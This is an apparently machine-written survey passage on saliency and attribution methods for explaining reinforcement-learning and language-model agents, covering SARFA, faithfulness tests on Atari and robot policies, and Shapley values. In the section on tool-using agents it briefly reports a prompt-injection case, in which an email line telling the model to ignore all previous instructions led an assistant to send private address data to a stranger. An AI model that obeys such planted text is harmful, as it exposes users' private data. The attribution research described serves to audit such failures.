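| Reward attribution | Which future rewards or states is the policy heading for? | The value estimates, or the environment if the method runs the policy forward | Expected outcomes |

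Researchers do not agree on a single classification. Milani and colleagues, for example, group reward decomposition with methods that trace an agent's behaviour to its training experiences. Some families have also received far more attention than others. Of the 54 works on feature importance, 32 use saliency maps and only five generate counterfactual states, although most questions people asked in the planning study were contrastive.

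## Saliency scores for the parts of an observation

A saliency map shows which parts of an observation affected an agent's output. To make one, a program takes the observation that led to the action and goes through its parts one at a time. The parts may be pixels, objects, chess pieces or messages. For each part the program does the following:

1. It alters the part and leaves the rest of the observation as it was.
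2. It runs the agent on the altered observation, without carrying out any action.
3. It scores the part by how much the agent's output has changed.

The scores form a heat map when laid over the original image. Methods differ in how they alter a part and in whether they compare the action probabilities, the value of the state or the Q-value of one action.

Saulières counts 32 works on saliency maps. Of these, 10 use this method and 15 use an attention mechanism, a component of the network that gives each part of the input a weight, which can be displayed. Others use gradients. Most of the experiments were on Atari games, where the observation is the screen.

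### Gradients

Gradient saliency makes the smallest possible alteration. If f is one of the network's outputs and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's saliency is the derivative

∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

This method is also called Jacobian saliency, after the matrix of such derivatives for all of a network's outputs. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, explain it as a linear approximation. Near the observed state, Q(s, a) is roughly wᵀs + b, where w is the list of derivatives, so a small change to a pixel with a large weight in w is enough to move the Q-value.

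Computing derivatives is faster than altering the parts one by one, because one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every pixel, while altering the parts takes many forward passes for each image (*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

However, a tiny change in one pixel seldom corresponds to anything that could happen in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, note that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, and they found the resulting maps hard to interpret. If a network were trained on the junction example, its derivative for "parcel present" would describe what happens when the feature drops from 1 to 0.999. The network's output could be flat there and still change completely when the parcel is gone. Computing gradients also requires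 access to the agent's internals, and the agent must be differentiable. Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible moves, is not differentiable.

### Blurring pixels and masking objects

Greydanus and colleagues therefore made larger changes. Covering part of an image with a grey square removes information, but it also adds edges and a colour that were not there before. They blurred a small region instead:

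I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is largest at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 around it, with all multiplications done pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in the game Pong, for example, makes its position less certain. Their agents were actor-critic networks, so each region received two scores:

- policy saliency: ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²
- value saliency: ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

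Here π(I) stands for the logits, the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. The researchers compared logits rather than probabilities because logits gave sharper maps. To save time, they blurred around only every fifth pixel in each direction, which reduces the number of altered images for an 80 by 80 pixel frame from 6,400 to 256.

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" uses saliency maps to revise its explanation of how at least one agent plays. Its Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. In play, the agent appeared to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim high. But while it was lining up the shot, its own paddle had high policy saliency scores and the ball had almost none. The paper concludes that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because this opponent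 is entirely predictable. That may be right, but the scores come from blurring only the latest frame, and the agent has a memory of earlier ones. A low score for the ball could also mean that the agent had already predicted where the ball was going.

A saliency map also helped explain why a weak agent played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The ghosts had low scores, and the agent kept running into them. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received no penalty for being caught. They also tested the method on agents they had deliberately trained to rely on hint pixels at the top of the screen, and the maps highlighted those pixels.

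Both of these scores are squared, so they cannot show whether a region counted for or against an action. The method of Iyer and colleagues keeps the sign and works on whole objects. Their program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures of them, paints one object over with the background colour, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where sₒ is the state without the object. A positive w marks a "good" object, one whose removal lowers the Q-value, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. In Ms. Pac-Man, a gradient map of the agent's choice to go right showed only a vague bright area, while the object map showed which items on the screen mattered and how much. The cost grows with the number of objects, which is usually small, but somebody has to supply the pictures.

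### SARFA

A part of the observation can affect the agent's output without having much to do with the action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6. The bishop traps Black's rook and queen, and the move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen, on d1, plays no part in it, but removing her would make the position far worse for White whatever the move, so value saliency and the change in Q both give her a high score. Policy saliency makes a different error. It highlights a black pawn on c6 because removing the pawn would change the policy by making another move, bishop to b4, more attractive, although the pawn has no bearing on the move to b6.

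Their method, Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), addresses each of these problems with a separate term. It needs only the agent's Q-values before and after the change for the actions possible in both states.

The term for specificity deals with the queen. It converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), with the sum over all actions b

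For the chosen action â, it then takes the drop in its share when state s becomes the altered state s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If removing the queen lowers every Q-value by the same amount c, each exponential is multiplied by exp(−c). This factor cancels, so Δp is 0.

This alone would not exclude the pawn. Removing it leaves the Q-value of the bishop's move to b6 unchanged and raises that of the move to b4, so the share of the chosen move falls and Δp is positive. The term for relevance therefore looks at how the other actions compare with one another. It leaves out â and computes the softmax shares of the remaining actions, P_rem, in both states. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new shares are from the old:

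D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) log [ P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a) ], with the sum over all actions except â

D is 0 if the other actions keep their shares and grows as they shift. To turn this into a number that is high when little has shifted, SARFA uses

K = 1 / (1 + D)

With the pawn gone, the move to b4 takes a larger share among the remaining moves, D rises and K falls. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

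S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is at most twice the smaller one, so a feature needs both a high Δp and a high K to score well. In the position with the bishop, the map highlights the pieces involved in the tactic and leaves out the queen and the pawn. The maps also differ between moves in the same position. In one example, a pawn on g7 has a high score for a queen move that protects it but not for the two other moves the researchers examined.

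To compare methods on more than hand-picked positions, Puri and colleagues took 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move, and asked three strong players (rated above 2200) to mark the pieces that mattered for that move. A majority vote settled disagreements. They measured how well each method's scores separated the marked pieces from the others. SARFA had an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one 92% of the time. It did better than the blurring method and the change in Q. The harmonic mean of SARFA's two terms also did better than either term alone and better than their ordinary average, geometric mean or minimum. SARFA's area under the curve stayed at 0.92 when they removed a random unmarked piece from each position.

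The experts, however, marked what makes the move good on the board, without access to Stockfish's calculations. Their agreement with SARFA is therefore evidence that the maps are plausible and fit the position, but weaker evidence that the maps are faithful to those calculations. Plausibility and faithfulness probably overlap a good deal, though, for a program that plays as well as Stockfish.

Puri and colleagues list some limitations of SARFA. It only removes things, so it can't give credit to an empty square, which in chess may be the reason for a move. Removing a piece may also produce an impossible position, so they had to exempt the kings. SARFA also alters only one feature at a time. If there were two identical parcels beyond the wet floor and the robot could collect only one, removing either would change nothing, so both would score zero.

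### Scores at the junction

Suppose the robot at the junction has the optimal Q-values for every combination of its three features. Without the parcel, the only reward for going Right is the −2 for the wet floor. Drying the floor changes that −2 to 0. Without the charger, going Left ends the episode with no reward. The Q-values for Wait also change, because the robot still acts optimally after waiting.

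| Alteration | Q(Right) | Q(Left) | Q(Wait) | Drop in Q(Right) | Value saliency | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 5 | 5.49 | | | |
| Remove the parcel | −2 | 5 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.605 | 0.67 |
| Dry the floor | 8.1 | 5 | 7.29 | −2 | 2 | −0.33 |
| Remove the charger | 6.1 | 0 | 5.49 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

Only removing the parcel changes the action. The drop in Q(Right) scores all three features sensibly. The parcel counts strongly in favour of going Right, the wet floor counts against it, and the charger makes no difference to its value. Value saliency ranks the wet floor above the parcel, because a dry floor raises the value of the junction by 2, while removing the parcel lowers it by only 1.1. The fall is small because the robot can still get 5 from the charger. Reading the value saliency scores as reasons for going Right would be the mistake Beechey and colleagues warn about.

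SARFA gives the parcel a score of 0.67. The softmax share of Right falls from 0.533 to 0.001, so Δp is 0.532. Wait was ahead of Left and is now behind it, which makes D 0.12 and K 0.893. The score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K.

The other two scores are negative, although Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1. Their paper does not discuss this case. Drying the floor makes Right more attractive, so its share rises to 0.671 and Δp is −0.138. K is 0.822, and the formula gives −0.33, which is lower than both of the numbers it is supposed to average. As Δp falls toward −K, the denominator approaches zero and the score goes to minus infinity. Once Δp is below −K, the score is positive. With K = 0.5 and Δp = −0.6, it would be +6 for a feature whose removal made the action much more attractive. One remedy is to set the score to 0 whenever Δp is negative. The map would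 then show only features that favor the action, and the wet floor would look as irrelevant as the charger.

The charger's negative score has a different cause. Removing the charger doesn't change Q(Right), but it takes away a competing option, so Right gets a larger share of what remains. When someone asks why the robot went Right rather than Left, the charger is one of the two things being compared, but the formula can't express that.

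The units of reward also affect SARFA scores. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the optimal policy, but it makes the softmax much sharper, and the parcel's score falls from 0.67 to 0.29. Adding potential-based shaping rewards doesn't change SARFA scores, because it shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. It can change the drop in Q(Right), because the potential may differ between the original and the altered state.

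### Language models with a history instead of a screen

Many newer agents are large language models that use tools such as search engines, email accounts or booking systems. The agent's observation is a history containing its instructions, the user's messages, earlier tool results, stored memories and its own previous steps. Its action is a piece of text, such as a reply or a command to a tool, and the model assigns a probability to any such text. Saliency can therefore be computed in the same way as before, by altering part of the history and measuring the change in the probability of the action.

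Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do this at two levels. At the upper level they divide the history into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one observation or one step by the agent. They reveal the components to the model in order and record how likely the eventual action a has become:

gain of Cᵢ = log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ₋₁)

A large gain means that the action became much more likely when the component first appeared. In one case, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 office chair. The component with the largest gain is an earlier message in which the user reports that they ignored the assistant's advice and bought an expensive laptop, which then helped earn $800.

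At the lower level they score the sentences within such a component, adding two quantities. "Drop" is the fall in the action's log-probability when the sentence is missing. "Hold" is the log-probability given the sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the full history up to that component. The full history appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels, and the sum is simply

log p(a | only the sentence) − log p(a | everything except the sentence)

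In the laptop message, the sentence about the $800 has the highest saliency score. In another case, an assistant reads an email and then sends private address data to a stranger. The highest score there belongs to a line in the email with an instruction to ignore all previous instructions.

Qian and colleagues open with an example in which a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent immediately issues a refund. Nothing in this case would have shown up as an error. The scores link the refund to a stored memory that refunds had earned high ratings.

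The test of the method covers only eight histories, all from one model, in which five people marked the sentences most likely to have led to the action. In 94% of cases, the method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five had marked, compared with 81% for leave-one-out, which uses the drop alone. These percentages equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may be only two passages.

### A larger benchmark

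*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger test, on 1,351 histories from existing safety and tool-use benchmarks. For each history, a language model proposed which component was the main cause of the final behaviour, and the labels then went through automatic checks and human review. The table shows how often each method ranked that component first, among the 1,349 histories on which the researchers ran both methods.

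| Behaviour | Histories | Likelihood gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusing an unsafe request | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Neither method is reliable, and which one is better depends on the behaviour, probably in part because of repetition in the history. The likelihood gain credits the first text that makes an action likely, while leave-one-out credits text that nothing else in the history can replace. If the agent restates a user's request in its plan, deleting the original message may make little difference. The results for ordinary tasks are consistent with this. When the user's instruction came right before the action, both methods always found it, but those 117 cases are trivial because the only other candidate was the system's instructions. When there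 was at least one step in between, leave-one-out found the cause in only 12% of cases and the likelihood gain in 47%.

Accuracy was lower for the other behaviours too when the cause was further from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out was right 85% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action and 37% of the time otherwise.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some histories allow more than one reasonable explanation. The labels also record what a careful reader takes to be the cause, not the results of intervening on the agent, so a method could in principle lose marks for correctly identifying an influence that no reader would suspect.

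### Removing a step or drawing it again

Deleting a step from the history, like removing a king from a chessboard, can produce an input that the agent might never normally see. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) therefore resamples the step from the agent's own policy instead of deleting it. This also requires rerunning the later steps, and the method used to rerun them matters.

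Mahale's example has four steps. Step 2 looks something up and gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 copies that result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the results of steps 2 and 4. Steps 1 and 3 affect nothing. Suppose steps 2 and 4 both gave 1, so the outcome was 1. Redrawing step 1 and rerunning every later step with fresh randomness lowers the expected outcome to 0.5. Redrawing step 2 in the same way has the same effect. Steps 1 and 2 therefore get the same score, even though, of the two, only step 2 affects the outcome, because redrawing step 1 also reruns step 2.

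Reusing the original random numbers for the later steps solves this, and steps 1 and 3 then score exactly zero. But in the one run in ten where step 4 reverses the result, step 2 also scores zero. Step 4 turns a 1 from the lookup into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so the average is one half either way. A step can therefore score zero even if it affected the outcome. Two rules for picking the responsible step also disagreed in 52 of 60 simulated runs. One picked the last step that still affected the outcome, which was step 4, and the other picked the step with the largest effect, which was usually step 2. Mahale considers both choices defensible because they answer different questions. These results all come from a toy process simple enough to check by hand, as the planned test on a real system had not taken place.

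### Following a reason back to its source

In long histories, the text with the highest score often only passes on information from earlier text. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The assistant based this claim on a decision it had made several turns earlier, from the customer's health problem and an insurance entry in the booking. Scoring the whole conversation in one pass gives the highest score to the turn just before the claim, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. *SIRCA* (2026) notes a similar problem in tracing failures, where effects on the final outcome are often not enough to distinguish the step that introduced an error from those that passed it on.

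Tang and colleagues apply the scoring repeatedly. Their program finds the three turns that matter most for the claim, then the turns that matter most for each of those, and stops when it reaches something the user or the system supplied. If it reaches a tool result, it continues from the command that produced the result. On 3,970 passages from 685 conversations, this raised the share of true sources found from 11–38%, depending on the setting, to 82–94%. Language models produced most of the reference answers here as well.

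There may also be several sources because an action has several aspects. When an agent cancels a reservation, a company policy may explain why it was allowed to cancel, while the user's first message explains which reservation it chose. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, make the scores depend on the question. For each question, their program writes an alternative action that lacks the aspect in question, such as proceeding without committing to that reservation number. It shows a small language model the history and asks it to choose between the real action and the alternative. The score of each word (strictly, each token) is

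‖∇J‖₁ × exp(R / τ)

J is the model's preference for the real action over the alternative, and the first factor is the size of J's gradient with respect to that word. R measures how similar the word is to the words of the question, and τ sets how much that similarity counts. The method returns to gradient saliency for the same reason as in Atari games, which is that it needs less computation. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while methods that alter the history piece by piece needed between 41 and 64 forward passes on average. The scores also depend on the question. When the researchers kept the action fixed but asked about a different aspect, the original source dropped well down the ranking.

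The method's main evaluation used 1,041 questions from a benchmark of 1,396. A combination of three small models named the right source for 64.5% of them, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models prompted directly. The small models did better than Claude on questions about which policy governed an action (86% against 54%), but worse on questions about where a particular value came from (36.5% against 67.7%). In most of their errors on the second type, they picked a later mention of the value. In one case, an agent found a postcode in a customer's old order and used it twice, and the method pointed to the first use instead of the order.

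This study used small models to explain the actions of separate agents. Liu and colleagues say that they trace an action to its basis in the visible record, not to causes inside the acting model. Their results support this distinction, because some small models that were worse at reproducing the agent's actions were better at finding the annotated sources. An auditor can use such scores to find which policy or message supports an action, but the agent itself may have relied on something else.

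## Tests of whether saliency maps reflect the policy

People tend to conclude more from a saliency map than the scores support. A bright patch over a gap in a brick wall means that the network's output changed when a program altered that part of the picture, but a viewer may well conclude that the agent is aiming at the gap. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers draw such conclusions, how often they test them, and whether the tests support them.

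### Claims that researchers base on saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. For all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and for 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experiments. In one case, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so the researchers placed an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent did not collect it. The 43 claims without further experiments include one by Greydanus and colleagues that their Pong agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves.

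Some claims were too vague to test. One was that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues say it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. They recommend stating claims in a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim for it. In the recommended form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball there. This version can be checked, because if the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be salient too.

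### Pictures the game never produces

Altering pixels is a poor way to test whether a saliency map reflects the policy. A game program draws the screen from a record of the game's state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and no state produces a screen with one blurred region. Training shapes a network's output only for the kinds of picture it receives, so its output for a half-blurred ball may be close to arbitrary. This is called the off-distribution objection to saliency maps.

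At the junction, every feature is either true (1) or false (0), so the equivalent of blurring would be to set "parcel present" to 0.5. A network trained only on ones and zeros will produce some output for 0.5, but its training didn't determine what that output should be. A large change in output could mean that the policy depends on whether a parcel is present, or only that the input is unlike the training data, and the saliency score doesn't distinguish between the two.

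Atrey and colleagues therefore altered the state of the game and used the game to render new images from it. They worked in ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which a researcher can set every part of the state. They aimed to change the state while preserving the concept in the claim. For example, mirroring the wall in Breakout moves the tunnel but keeps it intact. They trained actor-critic agents on two games and made gradient, blurring and object saliency maps of the altered states.

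### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Shifting the bricks sideways in Breakout made the tunnel less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, but moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not restore the original saliency pattern. Mirroring the whole scene did not restore it either. The tunnel's salience depended on its position, which contradicts the idea that this agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

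The other two cases come from Amidar, a Pac-Man-like game in which the player has to cover a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, the researchers reset the displayed score to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent did worse under these changes, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score over time stayed close to what it had been with the normal display. The four correlations between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper describes all but one of them as insignificant, although its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three. All four are weak, since even the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variance.

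This case counts only partly against saliency maps. They correctly marked the score as something the agent depended on, since tampering with it harmed the agent's play. They did not show how the agent used the score or how much a given change to it would harm play. The agent also never saw a score that counts down from 3,000 in training, so the off-distribution objection applies to this experiment as well.

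In the last case, enemies close to the player appeared more salient, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for them. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies nearer and further away. For object saliency, the correlations after they moved the enemies lay between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant. For the blurring maps, distance and saliency were weakly correlated in the recorded frames (between −0.19 and −0.32), but after the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was significant for only one of the five enemies. They conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and cannot support an explanation without other evidence.

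### Faulty maps and mistaken viewers

When a hypothesis based on a saliency map is false, the map may have misrepresented the agent, or the viewer may have misread an accurate map. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, make this objection to the case studies. It fits the Breakout case well, where Atrey and colleagues assumed that a learned policy should treat mirrored scenes alike. A network that had learned to respond to a tunnel in one place would produce the maps they found, and those maps would be accurate.

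Huber and colleagues therefore ran two tests that need no human interpretation. Their agents were deep Q-networks, a kind of value network, trained on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They took 1,000 states from each game and compared SARFA and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues with three others:

- Occlusion covers a small patch of the screen with a plain colour and records the change in the chosen action's Q-value.
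- RISE covers many random combinations of regions and scores each pixel by the Q-values of the pictures in which it was visible.
- LIME divides the screen into segments, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from the segments that remain.

### Randomising the network's layers

The first test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a paper on image classifiers. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so an explanation of what it learned should change when the weights do. For example, if the gradient is used to explain the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the explanation is (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do. The test replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on back to the first layer. After each replacement, it computes a new map and measures how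 similar it is to the original. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

Of the five methods, only the one by Greydanus and colleagues failed, because its maps stayed similar when the output layer was random. This is a serious fault, because the output layer converts the network's internal features into values for the actions. When Huber and colleagues modified the method, covering regions in black instead of blurring them made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

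They suggest that the original score picks up a general disturbance in the outputs, and a short calculation supports this. Let h be the change that blurring causes in the signals entering the output layer, and let W be the matrix of that layer's weights. The original score is then

½ ‖Wh‖²

If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, the average of this score is proportional to ‖h‖². A random output layer therefore gives, on average, a map of how strongly each region disturbs the earlier layers, which may look much like the original map. The change in a single action's Q-value is w · h, where w is that action's row of W. This change can be positive or negative and depends on the learned weights.

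LIME's maps were also highly similar on one of the three measures, but this is probably harmless. All its maps of a given state use the same segments, so they share the same edges.

Huber and colleagues use this test only to identify methods that do not work at all, and passing it does not show that a method is good. Even that use is disputed, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. Its modified tests included images of several objects where only one determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation, two gradient methods, both passed the modified tests, so the results gave no reason to prefer either.

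### Uncovering the most salient pixels first

An insertion test starts with the whole input altered and restores it piece by piece, beginning with the most salient parts. If the map is faithful, the output for the chosen action should rise quickly. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

In the junction example, suppose all three features start as false, so that going Right is worth 0. SARFA and the drop in Q(Right) both rank the parcel first, then the charger, then the wet floor. Restoring the features in that order gives Q-values for Right of 0, 8.1, 8.1 and 6.1, with an average of 5.58. Value saliency ranks the wet floor first, then the parcel, then the charger, which gives 0, −2, 6.1 and 6.1, with an average of 2.55. SARFA and the drop in Q(Right) therefore score higher on this test as explanations of the action's value.

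When the input is a screen image, the tester also has to choose what the altered image looks like. Huber and colleagues ran the test once starting from a black screen and once starting from random noise, restoring about 1.2% of the pixels at each step. Because a Q-value combines how good the state is with how good the action is, they measured two outputs, using the Q-value for the state's value and the advantage for the action's merit. The table gives the average scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better.

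| Map | Q-value, from black | Q-value, from noise | Advantage, from black | Advantage, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
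| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When the test started from a black screen, SARFA with black circles had the best advantage score in three of the four games, and LIME had the best in Breakout. Occlusion with black patches had the best Q-value score in Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME had the best in the other two. In the maps the researchers looked at, SARFA never marked the displayed score, while all the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but is usually little help in choosing the next move.

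The colour used to alter the image mattered as much as the method. Occlusion with black patches did very well when the test started from a black screen, but worse than a random map when it started from noise. Grey patches gave the opposite results. Blurring is meant to avoid having to choose a colour, but SARFA with blurred circles did well only when the test started from noise. RISE came closest to working in every version of the test, though it scored well below methods whose alteration suited the test.

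In the main comparison, random maps scored higher than every method on advantage from noise in Frostbite (0.40 against at most 0.38) and Space Invaders (0.89 against at most 0.87). The standard deviations were 1.2 and 4.2, so these results show that the methods did no better than chance, not that they did worse. With grey patches or blurred circles as the alteration, occlusion and SARFA scored higher than the random maps in both games.

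The off-distribution objection also applies to the insertion test, because the test gives the agent black or noisy screens that never occur in the game. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) raises the same problem for insertion and deletion tests on image classifiers. A deletion test removes the most salient parts first and measures how quickly the output falls. Insertion measures whether the marked parts are sufficient to produce the output, and deletion measures whether they are necessary. Both properties are among the conflicting criteria in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

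### Learning what to hide

One response to these results is to build better maps. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that altering one region at a time misses the joint effect of several regions. Their method, VisionMask, trains a second network to produce a mask for each possible action. The agent should choose the same action when it sees only the parts that the chosen action's mask keeps, and should have no preference among actions when it sees only the parts that mask hides.

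The VisionMask paper compares the method with five others in six environments. One test measured how often the agent took the same action when it saw only what the map marked. In Super Mario Bros., this happened 95.9% of the time with VisionMask, 80.5% with RISE, and 16.9% with SARFA and with the method of Greydanus and colleagues. In a motorway driving simulator, SARFA reached 97.6%, close to VisionMask's 98.1%, while RISE reached 82.5%. VisionMask's lead is unsurprising, since its training rewards nearly the same thing that the test measures. The figures for RISE are hard to interpret because its maps were almost uniform and so left most of the picture visible.

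The ranking again depended on the test. In Seaquest, SARFA was second only to VisionMask on deletion but second from last on insertion. What filled the hidden parts also mattered. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask did best on insertion when it filled them with the game's background and best on deletion when it filled them with black.

### Tests on robot policies

Some of the most detailed recent tests use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) tested maps of one such model on two sets of simulated tasks, Meta-World and LIBERO. After the network divided each image into patches, they hid some of them, and the robot acted on the rest. They made a new map at each new observation. They compared their gradient-based maps with attention-based maps and with hiding regions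 at random. The table gives the percentage of tasks the robot completed. A faithful map should give a low figure when its top patches are hidden and a high one when only those patches are visible.

| Regions chosen by | Meta-World, top 10% hidden | Meta-World, only top 30% visible | LIBERO, top 10% hidden | LIBERO, only top 30% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 65.8 | 12.6 | 84.5 | 4.8 |
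| Attention in early layers | 35.4 | 22.8 | 41.5 | 56.0 |
| GRAF-VLA | 18.8 | 47.8 | 59.5 | 37.0 |

Both kinds of map beat chance by a wide margin, a clearer result than in the Atari benchmark. Which map was better still depended on the tasks and on whether the researchers had the robot carry out the altered actions. In Meta-World, hiding the patches that GRAF-VLA chose did far more damage over a whole episode, but hiding those chosen by the attention maps changed the robot's next planned actions slightly more.

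The GRAF-VLA maps also highlighted corners of the image that were irrelevant to the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to a known property of vision transformers, the type of network that processes the images, which store information about the whole image in patches with little content of their own. A bright corner may therefore accurately show what the network uses, even though nothing visible in that corner explains why.

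In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) hid larger parts of the input. They divided each episode into phases, replaced one whole input, such as the wrist camera or the written instruction, during one phase, and reran the episode to see whether the robot still succeeded. On their deletion test, where a higher score means a larger loss of success, ranking inputs by their effect on success scored 0.81. Ranking them by the immediate change in the action, which is closer to ordinary saliency, scored 0.67, and a random ranking scored 0.28. The test favours the first ranking because both measure success. The immediate change may still better explain why the robot made a particular movement.

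The choice of replacement mattered less here than in the Atari benchmark. Kim and Park tried four replacements (an average input, grey, blur and noise), and the resulting rankings correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.82. The rankings shared 86% to 93% of their top three inputs. Replacing a whole camera image is a much coarser change than covering a few pixels, which may be why the rankings were more stable.

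### Maps as hypotheses and warnings

Even a saliency map that is unreliable as an explanation can suggest what to investigate. The Ms. Pac-Man map, for example, led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps this way and then running an experiment. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) builds such experiments into a benchmark based on Crafter, an open-world game. It treats editing the state and running the agent on the edited state as inherently faithful, and feature scores as useful but potentially noisy evidence.

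Saliency maps may also help predict which plans are risky. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made maps for three driving systems that plan a route from six camera views. They reduced each map to three numbers describing how concentrated it was, on the theory that a planner relying on a small part of the scene is easier to mislead. Given one plan that would hit something and one that would not, a simple statistical model using these numbers rated the first as riskier about 77% of the time, and it did equally well on scenes it had not seen. Using the counts and positions of objects in the scene instead gave only 55% to 64%. All the tests used recorded drives, so the systems' plans never affected what happened next.

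## Shapley values for the features of a state

A saliency method that removes one feature at a time can miss a feature that matters, such as either of two identical parcels. One remedy is to hide the features in every combination and average the effects. The Shapley value does this with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

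### Dividing the result of a game

In cooperative game theory, a game has a set F of n players and a characteristic function v, which gives the amount v(C) that any group C of them can obtain. Suppose the players join one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises v. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. As a sum over the groups C that do not contain player i, it is

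φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where |C| is the number of players in C. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in C arrive before i.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. The value v of a group of parties is 1 if the group has a majority and 0 otherwise. No party has a majority alone, but any two do, so the party that arrives second always adds 1 and the others add nothing. Each party arrives second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, which means that C has as much voting power as A or B despite having far fewer seats.

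Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the result that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between the result with everyone and the result with no one.
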